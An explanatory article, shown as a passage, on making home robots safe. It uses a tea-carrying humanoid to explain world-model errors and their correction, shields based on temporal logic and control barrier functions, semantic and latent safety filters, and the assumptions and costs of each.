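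The world model predicts that the faulty plan will give a fast trip without a spill, so the plan will probably score highest and the robot will carry it out. An error that affects one plan in a hundred can therefore spoil most of the robot's decisions. A shield that checked the plan with the same world model might miss the error too.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy for a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, exploited an error in its world model. The robot had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, but the policy learned that if the hand moved into a lifting pose, the model showed the box jumping into its grasp. To correct the model, the researchers ran the faulty policy on the real robot and recorded what happened. This was reasonable with a box in a laboratory, but a robot maker could not do the same with a policy that carries hot tea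 too fast past a child.

According to *VLAW* (2026), the shortage of failures in robot recordings also makes world models too optimistic, and these models are poor at predicting frequent contact and deformable objects. *VLAW* corrects its model with recordings of real attempts, including failures. *WorldGuide* (2026) generates failures in a simulator by adding noise to the robot's commands, moving objects around and running half-trained policies. A changing policy may expose new errors even in a corrected model, so *WoVR* (2026) keeps refining the world model as the policy learns.

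Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose using comparisons to repair the world model. Their example is a pair of imagined routes through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three by cutting through a wall. A person asked which route is better may choose the short one and so reward the exploit, but will choose the long one if asked which is more realistic. The software fits the answers about realism with the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing each motion's reward with the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to the motion.

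RENEW directs the questions to places where several versions of the world model disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for questions about randomly chosen places. A program with access to the true rules supplied all the answers, and the tests covered only small grid worlds and simple control tasks.

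People would probably be good at spotting a robot arm that passes through a cat, but they would find it much harder to judge whether tea would spill at 0.9 metres per second. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say they target obvious violations, not subtler physics such as the motion of fluids. For the tea robot, an error about fluids may be more dangerous because the clip would look normal.

### This cat and this rug

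A world model trained in other people's homes has no data on this owner's cat or the rug that slides on the hall floor. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven world models predict the effect of small changes to a scene. They ran robot policies in a physics simulator, which stood in for reality, and moved, turned or resized one object at a time. They then picked 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes.

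The world models underestimated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons, or 95.2%. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four models predicted that the policy would do better, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with large changes, so the 95.2% figure doesn't apply to every rearrangement of furniture. But large changes matter most for safety, and a maker who relied on the models would have thought the policies much more robust than they were.

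Starting the simulation from the owner's room is a partial remedy. *World-Gymnast* (2026) needs only one camera image of the real scene to begin imagined trials, and adding extra objects to such images improved the real robot's performance. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) rebuilds household tidying tasks as digital twins, simulated copies matched to the real scene, robot and cameras. Either method could include the owner's rug in the robot's training.

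The simulation also needs to reflect how things in the home behave. A photograph shows where the rug lies but not how easily it slides, and where the cat is sleeping but not whether she runs between the robot's feet when she hears it coming. Training with simulated cats that sit still, flee or attack the robot could produce a policy that copes with all of them, but how often this cat does each would still be a guess.

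### Watching a clip and standing beside the robot

Clips also leave out much of what the owner will experience. DROPJ's user watched small images of a car from above. A home robot could produce much better pictures, but they would not convey how it feels when a 30-kilogram machine comes up behind the sofa with a hot drink. Someone might approve 0.8 metres per second on a phone and then flinch when the robot moves at that speed. A simulated trip could also look alarming even though the real robot is quiet and steady.

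The ReQueST and DROPJ experiments did not have people judge the same behaviour both on a screen and in person. The exoskeleton users in ROIAL, by contrast, felt every gait they labelled. Until a study compares on-screen and in-person judgements of home robots, it is safer to treat an owner's choice between imagined clips as a prediction of what they will like. Clips are more useful for ruling behaviour out, since an owner can reject a trip that spills tea on a guest without standing next to the robot.

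The camera's position can also hide a problem. A view from above makes the distance between the robot and the sofa easy to see, but a guest on the sofa may mind most that the robot approaches from behind. The maker could also show the trip from the guest's seat.

### What the robot still has to learn physically

In simulation, the tea robot can learn to walk, steer around furniture and keep a mug level, and the owner can watch bad trips that no real robot should make. The robot must still measure how well its feet grip the home's floor and how far the tea sloshes in the owner's mug, which it can do in an empty room with cold water. It can learn how the cat, the children and the owner react to it only when they are present. *MolmoB0T* likewise acknowledges that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work, including its own failures and the moments when people step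 in.

The robot may need only a few of these physical trials. In the earlier example, the 30 trips for 15 comparisons carried about a 3% chance of harm. If imagined clips settled 12 of the comparisons, the robot would make only six real trips, and the chance would fall to about 0.6%. But this assumes that those six trips are no riskier than the other 24. The remaining trips may well be the ones that the simulator predicted least accurately, so the robot should begin them slowly and with plenty of clearance, however well it did in simulation.

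## Shields that override unsafe commands

Even if the tea robot starts its real trips slowly, a policy that is still learning may command it to walk straight at a guest. A shield, or safety filter, is software that checks each command as the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a shield consists of a monitor that evaluates the proposed command and a mechanism that substitutes a safer one. If both parts work, the robot stays within its limits even when the policy is badly trained or exploring.

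A shield checks the robot's commands throughout a trip and can make a small change, such as slowing the robot from 0.8 to 0.6 metres per second. A training constraint affects which policy the robot learns, but it doesn't check that policy's commands afterwards. An emergency stop acts while the robot is moving, but it can only stop the robot, and usually somebody must press a button or a sensor must register contact first. A planner can refuse a whole job, such as carrying tea through a room full of toddlers, but that doesn't help if a toddler walks in halfway through an approved trip.

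A shield also has to look ahead, because an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a situation where an accident is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the central difficulty. For example, a robot walking towards a guest at 1.4 metres per second may already be too close to stop before hitting them.

### Shields built from a written rule

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield for systems with a limited number of situations and actions. The method has five steps:

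1. An engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "always" and "in the next step".
2. The engineer writes a simplified model of the surroundings that includes everything they might do.
3. Software combines the rule and the model into a game. The surroundings and the robot take turns, and the robot loses if it ever breaks the rule.
4. The software finds every position from which the robot can avoid losing, whatever the surroundings do.
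5. While the robot runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep it in those positions.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before the controller could close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The software built the shield by solving a game with 602 positions, which took less than a second.

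The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose and then replace an unsafe choice. Replacement also works with a policy that is already trained, without retraining it.

For the tea robot, an engineer might write the rule "never be in the hallway at the same time as a person". Because a person can walk in at any moment, the shield could only guarantee this by keeping the robot out of the hallway altogether, and the robot could never deliver the tea. A more practical rule is that the robot must not enter an occupied hallway and must stop within one second if somebody comes in.

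### The smallest safe correction

A walking robot's speed and position vary continuously, so a list of situations describes them poorly. Engineers often use a barrier function instead, a number that is zero or more inside the safe set and that the shield keeps from falling below zero. If the tea robot must stay 0.4 metres from a person, a simple choice is

h = distance to the person − 0.4

A shield could wait until h reached zero and only then forbid the robot to come closer. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a condition that applies throughout the safe set. In its simplest form it is

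rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The rate constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining distance. When h is large, the robot may approach quickly, and as h shrinks, it must slow down. At each moment, the shield solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here x is the current state, u_policy is the policy's command, u is the command the robot carries out, and ḣ is the rate of change of h. If the policy's command meets the condition, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the shield picks the closest command that does.

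Suppose a person is 1.0 metre away, so h is 0.6 metres, and α is 1 per second. The distance may then shrink by at most 0.6 metres per second. If the person is standing still, the robot may walk towards them at up to 0.6 metres per second. If the person approaches at 0.5 metres per second, the robot may approach at only 0.1 metres per second. The table gives the robot's maximum speed towards the person at several distances. Negative numbers mean that the robot must back away.

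| Distance (m) | Person standing still (m/s) | Person approaching at 0.5 m/s (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |

A robot that always approached a stationary person at the highest allowed speed would be 0.62 metres away after one second and 0.43 metres after three, and would never quite reach 0.4 metres. If a sensor error let it get as close as 0.3 metres, h would be −0.1 and the condition would make it back away at at least 0.1 metres per second.

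The condition limits only movement towards the person. If the policy commands 0.8 metres per second at an angle of 60 degrees to the person's direction, the robot approaches at 0.4 metres per second and the shield changes nothing. At 30 degrees, it approaches at about 0.69 metres per second. The shield lowers the approach speed to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot passes slightly wider than the policy commanded.

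With α at 2 per second, the robot could walk towards the stationary person at 1.2 metres per second instead of 0.6. But to keep meeting the condition, it would have to slow down four times as sharply, at 2.4 metres per second squared instead of 0.6, which would strain the brakes more and make the tea more likely to spill.

A shield that makes the smallest correction can also leave a robot stuck. The title of *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) refers to this problem. The robot settles at a point other than its goal and returns to that point after a small push. Suppose several guests stand in a row between the robot and the coffee table. The policy keeps commanding the robot forwards and the shield only reduces its speed, so it creeps up to the guests and stops. A planner is needed to route it around them.

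### Keeping a way out

The calculation above assumes that the robot can slow to a new speed limit instantly. Suppose instead that it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, an illustrative figure, and is walking at 1.4 metres per second when somebody steps out of a doorway 1.0 metre ahead. It needs 1.4² / (2 × 1) = 0.98 metres to stop, so it stops 2 centimetres from the person.

Ames and colleagues allow for limited brakes by choosing an evasive manoeuvre in advance, such as braking hard or swerving. They then define h as the smallest safety margin the robot would have at any point if it began the manoeuvre now. For a robot braking towards a stationary person, this gives

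h = distance − speed² / (2 × braking rate) − 0.4

At 1.0 metre, h stays at zero or above for speeds up to about 1.1 metres per second. At 1.4 metres per second, the robot needs at least 1.38 metres. This would help only if the shield assumed that somebody might be standing behind the doorway and slowed the robot before anyone appeared.

Other shields check the manoeuvre by simulating it. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) introduced one for robot arms that learn near people. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, explain how it works at each update:

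1. The software computes a plan in which the robot follows the policy for one short step and then brakes to a complete stop.
2. It works out every place the robot and each part of a person's body could reach in that time, assuming that people move at up to 1.6 metres per second.
3. If those regions never overlap, the robot takes the step and the software stores the braking part of the plan.
4. If they do overlap, the robot carries out the last braking plan that passed the check.

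The robot starts from a standstill and always has a braking plan that passed the check, so the guarantee holds at every step. If the tea robot walks at 0.8 metres per second and the check runs every 0.1 seconds, it moves 0.08 metres before braking and 0.32 metres while braking. It stops after 0.9 seconds, in which time a person could cover 1.44 metres, so the robot and the person must start at least 1.84 metres apart. If the robot walks at 0.4 metres per second, 0.92 metres is enough.

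Thumm and colleagues' newer version, SARA shield, allows contact as long as the robot's moving part has too little kinetic energy to cause pain or injury. It also checks whether the robot could trap the person against something, because a body that is free to move can safely withstand contact forces up to 20 times higher than a trapped one. Allowing low-energy contact lets an arm work faster near people, but the energy limit wouldn't prevent a gentle bump from spilling a hot drink and scalding someone.

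How often a shield interrupts the robot depends on when it assumes the backup manoeuvre will start. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared three methods in simulation. Backup CBF uses the manoeuvre to define a barrier function and makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy it. Model predictive shielding checks whether the robot could follow its policy for one update and then switch safely to the backup. Gatekeeper looks for the longest time the robot could follow its policy and still switch safely.

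In one test, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 metres per second. Its backup manoeuvre was to hide in a recess in the wall. In the other test, a car had to decide whether to change lanes.

| Method | Time under the policy's control, hallway | Reached the end of the hallway | Time under the policy's control, road |
|---|---|---|---|
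| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

With the first two methods, the robot kept retreating to the recess, even when it could have continued safely. With gatekeeper, it hid while the obstacle passed and then walked to the end. But gatekeeper searched up to 10 seconds ahead and then simulated a backup lasting up to 12 seconds. Both steps require knowing where the obstacle will be, and a home robot can't predict a child's movements that far ahead. If the robot allowed for everything the child might do, it would lose much of gatekeeper's advantage.

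The choice of backup manoeuvre also matters. In *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023) gave a tracked robot several and trained a network to pick the one that best suited its driver's intentions. Each manoeuvre was designed to keep the robot safe, so a wrong choice would mainly frustrate the driver.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that a shield will keep the robot in the safe set depends on certain assumptions, any of which can fail in a home.

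**The shield assumes the robot knows where people are.** Thumm and colleagues assume a known limit on the error and delay in measuring a person's position, and they used a motion-tracking system to meet it. A home robot with ordinary cameras may have much larger errors and delays. Suppose its measurement is 0.2 seconds old and a person is approaching at 0.5 metres per second. If the person appears to be 1.0 metre away, they are actually 0.9 metres away. The robot should stand still, but the shield lets it advance at 0.1 metres per second. The problem is worse if a child is hidden behind the sofa, because the shield has no position for them.

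**People move no faster than expected.** The barrier calculation used the person's current speed, which can change suddenly. If an engineer instead assumed that anyone may approach at 1.6 metres per second at any time, the barrier shield wouldn't let the robot move towards someone 2.0 metres away, even someone asleep on the sofa. The braking shield avoids this problem because it treats a stopped robot as safe, even if somebody then walks into it.

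Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers often weaken the safety requirement in this way and leave out unavoidable harm that others cause. That is a reasonable way to assign blame on a road, but it does little to protect a toddler who runs into a stationary robot and pulls hot tea down on herself.

**The model matches the robot.** A simple model may treat the robot as a point that moves exactly as commanded. But a walking humanoid sways, and its outstretched hand may hold the mug well ahead of its body, so the person could be 0.4 metres from the robot's chest and almost touching the tea. Simple models can still work for simpler machines. In *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), Guerrier, Soma and colleagues trained policies with a basic vehicle model, and a real four-wheeled robot then followed paths close to the simulated ones.

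The shield assumes that the robot's brakes work as measured. On a wet kitchen floor, the tea robot might brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared. At 0.8 metres per second, with 0.1 seconds between checks, it would then need 0.72 metres to stop instead of 0.40. Starting 1.0 metre from a stationary person, it would stop 0.28 metres away, closer than the 0.4-metre limit allows.

**A safe command may not exist.** Suppose one person is 0.6 metres in front of the robot and approaching at 0.5 metres per second, while another stands still 0.6 metres behind it. The robot must back away at 0.3 metres per second or more to satisfy the condition for the first person, but at no more than 0.2 metres per second to satisfy it for the second. In a narrow hallway, no command meets both conditions, so the optimisation problem has no solution. *Physical AI* therefore lists a fallback for failed optimisation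 among a shield's requirements. The robot could stop, but it may fall over if it is in mid-step, and a sudden stop can spill tea it is carrying.

Engineers can add a safety margin for each source of error. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) warn that methods for handling different errors may work well separately but make a robot extremely cautious when combined. They say that in practice engineers often give up the theoretical guarantee and adjust the settings until the robot performs well. The researchers therefore tried using people's preferences to choose the settings.

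Even when every assumption holds, the tea robot could keep 0.4 metres away from everyone and still spill tea on the rug or frighten the dog, because its rule restricts only distance.

### Credit for a corrected command

A shield changes what the policy learns. Suppose a robot is carrying tea to a guest. Its policy commands a speed of 0.8 metres per second, the shield reduces this to 0.6, and the tea arrives safely. The robot's designers have to choose whether the training software rewards the policy for commanding 0.8.

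Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train the policy when the shield replaces an unsafe command. The software can punish the rejected command, which teaches the policy to avoid it, or give that command the reward earned by its replacement. With the second option, the policy may learn that walking toward guests too fast earns a good reward. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because even punishment doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will never give an unsafe command.

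Experiments have given conflicting results on whether to penalise a robot when the shield rejects its commands. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot had to visit coloured squares on a grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. The only version to find the best route received no penalty for rejected commands and offered the shield a ranked list of three actions at a time. However, Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for each intervention improved training in tests on a simulated pendulum and a flying robot. A large penalty could teach the tea robot not to approach people at all, which would stop it from delivering tea.

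Corrections can also distort what the robot learns from its owner's comparisons. Suppose the policy commands 1.4 metres per second past the sofa on one trip and 0.8 on another, but the shield holds the robot to 0.6 both times. The trips look the same, so the owner picks one at random. If the software recorded the commanded speeds, it would treat random choices like this one as evidence that the owner doesn't care about speed. It should record what the robot actually did.

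### Policies that depend on their shield

A policy that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself. Guerrier and colleagues tested this in a simulated arena 1.5 metres square, where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for colliding, but a collision did not end the attempt. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with three ways of using a barrier function, and repeated the training with 10 random seeds.

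In the first, the barrier function overrode unsafe commands throughout training. The policy learned to reach the goal, but when the researchers switched the shield off, the robot drove through the obstacle. The training software had assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle. The shield had always steered the robot around it, so heading straight for the goal had never led to a collision.

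In the second, the software never overrode a command but penalised the policy for differing from the barrier function's suggestion near the obstacle. The policy did not learn to reach the goal or avoid the obstacle. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed to reach the goal.

In the third, the robot's command combined the policy's choice with the barrier function's, and the barrier function's share fell to zero during training. This policy learned to reach the goal and then to avoid the obstacle, and kept doing both with the shield off. It also learned to get out of the obstacle after a collision. The researchers tested one trained policy of each kind on the real wheeled robot from 10 starting positions, again without the shield, and saw similar behaviour.

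This is a good reason to reduce the shield's influence gradually in simulation, where collisions are harmless. Doing the same in a home would be reckless, because the policy learned to avoid the obstacle only as it became free to hit it. A maker could train the tea robot this way in a simulator and then keep the shield fully on around people. If a camera later missed a guest, the policy might still steer around them, as long as it didn't rely on the same camera.

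### Whether a shield limits performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield can make a robot safer without worsening its performance, though many researchers have assumed otherwise. The theorem applies to a perfect shield, which replaces only commands that could take the robot out of the largest possible safe set.

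The shield leaves unchanged every command that a perfectly safe robot could use, and replaces every unsafe command with a safe one. It therefore removes no safe behaviour, and the policy can't gain anything by being reckless. As a result, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. Standard learning algorithms that would find the best policy without a shield will also find the best policy with one.

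The comparison is only with other safe policies. If the owner wants the robot to carry tea at 1.4 metres per second but the safe limit near people is 0.6, the shield still makes the robot move more slowly near people than the owner would like.

Oh and colleagues tested their result on a simulated car in two tasks: driving to a goal past pillars, and driving quickly around a circle inside a square wall. One shield simulated the car taking its next step and then following a fallback policy, and allowed the step only if the car could then come to a stop. It allowed no safety violations in five training runs per task. Policies trained with this shield scored at least as well as those trained without one, and in the circle task they scored higher and learned faster.

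A second shield used a neural network's estimate of which situations were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either method without a shield. One of those methods limited average cost, as the constraints in the constrained Markov decision process do, and had the most violations in the goal task.

The tea robot's shield will also block some safe commands because of its safety margins. This can keep a robot from finishing its task, as happened with two of the three shields in Kim and colleagues' hallway test, although both kept the robot safe. A maker could recover some of the lost performance with sensors that allow smaller margins or brakes that stop the robot sooner.

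The theorem also assumes that the world responds to the robot in the same way throughout training. In a home, this can change when a baby learns to crawl or the family gets a dog, and a shield built before the change may permit commands that are no longer safe.

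## Safety rules that depend on what objects are and how they relate

A shield that checks only distance treats every object alike. It would let the tea robot reach across an open laptop as long as neither the arm nor the mug touched it. This is harmless if the mug is empty, but a small spill from a full mug could ruin the laptop. A robot can also put a metal cup into a microwave without bumping into anything, and the cup becomes dangerous only when somebody turns the microwave on.

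*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which an owner asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still drag it to the floor by the cord. To prevent accidents like this, a shield needs rules that depend on what the objects are, what they contain and how they are connected.

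### Turning labels into motion limits

A semantic filter is a shield that derives limits on motion from the meaning of a scene. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built one for a Franka arm. It works in four steps:

1. A depth camera records 50 to 200 images of the scene, and software combines them into a 3D map with a label for each object.
2. A language model answers separate questions about the object in the gripper and each object in the scene: which positions are unsafe, whether the arm should approach with caution, and whether it may tilt what it is holding.
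3. Software turns the answers into limits on the arm's motion.
4. The shield checks each command, 45 times a second, and makes the smallest correction that satisfies the limits.

When a robot arm carries a cup of water near a laptop, the cup must stay upright and must not pass above the laptop, and the arm should approach the laptop cautiously. None of these limits applies when the arm holds a dry sponge. To enforce the rule against passing above the laptop, the software fits rounded shapes around it, stretches them upwards beyond the arm's reach and uses barrier functions to keep the gripper out of them. In one demonstration, "caution" meant approaching a boundary at no more than a quarter of the usual speed.

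The rule against tilting is a soft penalty because a hard limit on rotation could leave the software with no permitted command. The penalty cut the gripper's median rotation speed by 75%, but the gripper could still tilt enough to spill the water. For a robot carrying tea, the tilting rule may be the most important of the three.

People then steered the arm remotely through 40 trips with each of three set-ups: no filter, a geometric filter that ignored what the objects were, and the semantic filter. The table gives the average share of time the arm spent breaking at least one limit, for half of the combinations tested.

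| Object held and surroundings | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Lit candle, laptop and books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

In a real kitchen, the semantic filter also stopped trained policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

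The zeros show only that the arm obeyed the limits the language model had produced. They don't count dangers the model missed. On a test set of more than 50 rules, the model found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. When it had to produce all the rules for a scene at once, these figures fell to 78% and 29%. Brunke and colleagues adjusted their questions until they were satisfied with the model's accuracy on this test set, so it would probably do somewhat worse in an unfamiliar home. Nothing in their scenes moved unless the arm moved it, whereas a cat in a home can move at any time.

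### Rules for an unfamiliar building

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a semantic filter that works out its rules while the robot walks. A vision-language model receives the camera image and a general instruction, such as to follow pedestrian social norms. It identifies what matters in the image and chooses from four kinds of region: on a surface, near an object, around a hazard, or between several objects. For example, it may forbid the area around a wet-floor sign or the gap between two traffic cones.

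Another network finds these objects in the image, and depth data places the regions on a map of 20-centimetre squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of the points observed there are safe. A barrier function then keeps the robot within the safe squares.

The researchers tested CORE on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. In half of the 30 trials, the robot's controller tried to steer it somewhere unsafe. CORE succeeded in 86.6% of trials, preventing 13 of the 15 unsafe trips and allowing 13 of the 15 safe ones. A geometric filter allowed every trip, including the unsafe ones. One of CORE's four failures came from an overcautious rule, and the other three came from missed objects or misplaced boundaries. The robot never crossed a correctly placed boundary.

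In simulation, CORE succeeded in 95% of 60 trials. A version whose language model wrote its rules in advance, without seeing the building, succeeded in 55%.

CORE takes about 4.4 seconds to reason, and a tea robot walking at 0.8 metres per second covers 3.5 metres in that time. In one simulated trial, the vision-language model missed a wet-floor sign at first and recognised such hazards too late to help. CORE also discards measurements within 3 metres of the robot because nearby objects block the camera's view. If a toddler crawled out two metres ahead, CORE would not add the child to its map. A home robot would also need a faster distance shield.

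Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate that at least 90% of trips will avoid every unsafe region. They assume that the robot starts with 4 metres of safe space around it and that they have not overestimated how often CORE detects hazards. Even if both assumptions held in a home, a robot making four trips a day could still enter an unsafe region once every two and a half days on average.

Neither filter has an obvious way to handle the lamp cord. Their spatial rules restrict where the robot or its load may go, but the danger here is that moving the lamp could pull the cord and drag the pitcher with it. Tsai and colleagues recommend that the robot look from another angle or ask the owner before touching the lamp if it cannot see whether the cord passes through the pitcher's handle.

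### Learning when a spill has become unavoidable

Some harms are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to express as a region to avoid. Few people could write down which movements of a soft bag will spill the sweets inside it, though anyone can see when they have spilled. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces latent safety filters, which use images to learn which movements will cause such harms.

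The filter relies on a world model that compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that stands for the scene. People label images in which the failure has already happened, and software trains a classifier ℓ that is negative for those images and positive for the rest. It then calculates a safety value V for each latent state z:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), highest V(z′) that any action can reach }

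Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after the action. Suppose the tea robot has just jerked the mug but no tea has spilled yet, so ℓ is 0.8. If the best action is to brake gently, and this leads to a state with a value of 0.3, V is 0.3 and the robot can still prevent a spill. If the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2, V is −0.2 and a spill is unavoidable, although the picture still looks fine.

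The filter lets the policy act while the predicted value stays above a small threshold. Below that, it switches to a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest value. The software learns the values and the safety policy inside the world model, so the robot causes no further spills at this stage.

In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one failed attempt, the safety value indicated at step 14 that the red blocks would fall, and they lay flat at step 28. Over 50 attempts, the filter cut the share in which a red block fell from 36% to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block safely in the other 80%. An alternative filter, which estimated the risk of each action, reached 22%, but only at a setting where the arm failed to finish 70% of its attempts.

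A real Franka arm was then tested picking up an open bag of Skittles. The world model was trained on 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four of 15 with it. Three of those four spills lost a single sweet. The filter did not interfere with a policy that already lifted the bag properly.

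The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. The networks probably recognised the new bags well enough but could not predict how they would move. A filter trained on one mug might likewise fail with a taller one, even if it recognised both as mugs. To teach it about the taller mug, a maker would have to record more spills, which could be done with cold water.

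### When the world model is wrong

A latent filter inherits its world model's mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a latent filter for a simulated arm that had to lift a globe onto a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data included 1,286 failed attempts, but the filter still intervened only after the vase had tipped too far to be saved.

Their remedy uses the camera to check the world model's predictions. At each step, the software

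1. measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one it computes from the new image;
2. uses past errors to set a radius around its next prediction;
3. searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value;
4. hands control to the safety policy if that value is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the world model predicts a state with a value of 0.4. The original filter would do nothing. But if recent predictions have been poor, the radius may be wide enough to include a state with a value of 0.05, and the new filter would take over.

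The software sets the radius to a percentile of past errors and adjusts that percentile after each new error. If the radius is at the 80th percentile, for example, the software moves it to the 84th when the next error exceeds it and to the 79th when the next error is smaller. Over time, about one error in five exceeds the radius. A fixed cap keeps the search from straying too far, and the software starts at the cap and stays there until it has collected enough errors.

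In one simulation, a car went 1.5 times faster than expected on a slippery patch. The new filter steered it away from an obstacle, but three older filters let it crash. One of these, UNISafe, becomes cautious when several learned predictions disagree. The training data didn't include the slippery patch, so the predictions were all wrong but still agreed with one another.

With the simulated vase, the new filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When Cao and Bansal disrupted the world model's timing, the new filter completed the most attempts safely. UNISafe had fewer failures under this disruption, but it often stopped the arm from finishing.

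In 480 runs on a real Franka arm, the researchers replayed recorded attempts to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the recording included a sudden jerk, the new filter prevented many of the failures, while the original latent filter prevented few. When the images arrived about two thirds of a second late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

The method reacts to the world model's errors, so it helps only if they begin while the accident can still be avoided. The tea robot's first slip on a wet kitchen floor could provide a warning, but there would be none before a mug's handle snapped. The paper's mathematical result limits how often errors exceed the radius, but not how often accidents happen, and Cao and Bansal say the method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

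### How much safe behaviour a learned shield blocks

A filter that never let the robot move would prevent every spill, but it would be too cautious to be useful. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trace much of this overcaution to how the world model compresses images. If compression discards a detail that distinguishes a safe scene from a dangerous one, both can end up with the same latent state, and the filter has to treat them alike.

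Sorting similar latent states and actions into cells gives a way to measure the problem. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell containing at least one dangerous action. If the tea robot's records contain 1,000 safe actions and 400 of them share cells with dangerous ones, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can't block those dangerous actions without also blocking the 400 safe ones.

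They tested three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball towards a goal. The maze contains a block whose position is visible only in the camera images. The first design trains a classifier on the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second adds safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate network, called a safety encoder, to compress the images for the filter.

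To compare the designs fairly, Mootz and colleagues set each filter to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions, using a method called conformal calibration. Each filter gives every action a danger score and refuses those at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers scored 598 dangerous actions held out of training and took the 11th lowest score. A new dangerous action of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 11 in 599, or 1.8%.

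| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Safety labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With no filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters had even fewer wall collisions, mostly because they stopped the ball so often.

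The ordinary world model had discarded the block. In a test on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, it put both scenes of every pair into the same cell. The filter built on this model accepted only about 2% of all dangerous actions because it handled the walls well, but it accepted 15% of those that the block made dangerous. A tea robot could similarly meet an overall safety target by avoiding furniture while missing many of the dangers around a crawling baby. The exact figures come from one simulated maze, but a maker should test each kind of hazard separately.

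### Lost history and unsafe stops

An image may also lack information the robot needs to judge safety. A hot glass can look just like a cold one, as Tsai and colleagues note, so a robot with ordinary cameras cannot tell whether a spill would scald someone.

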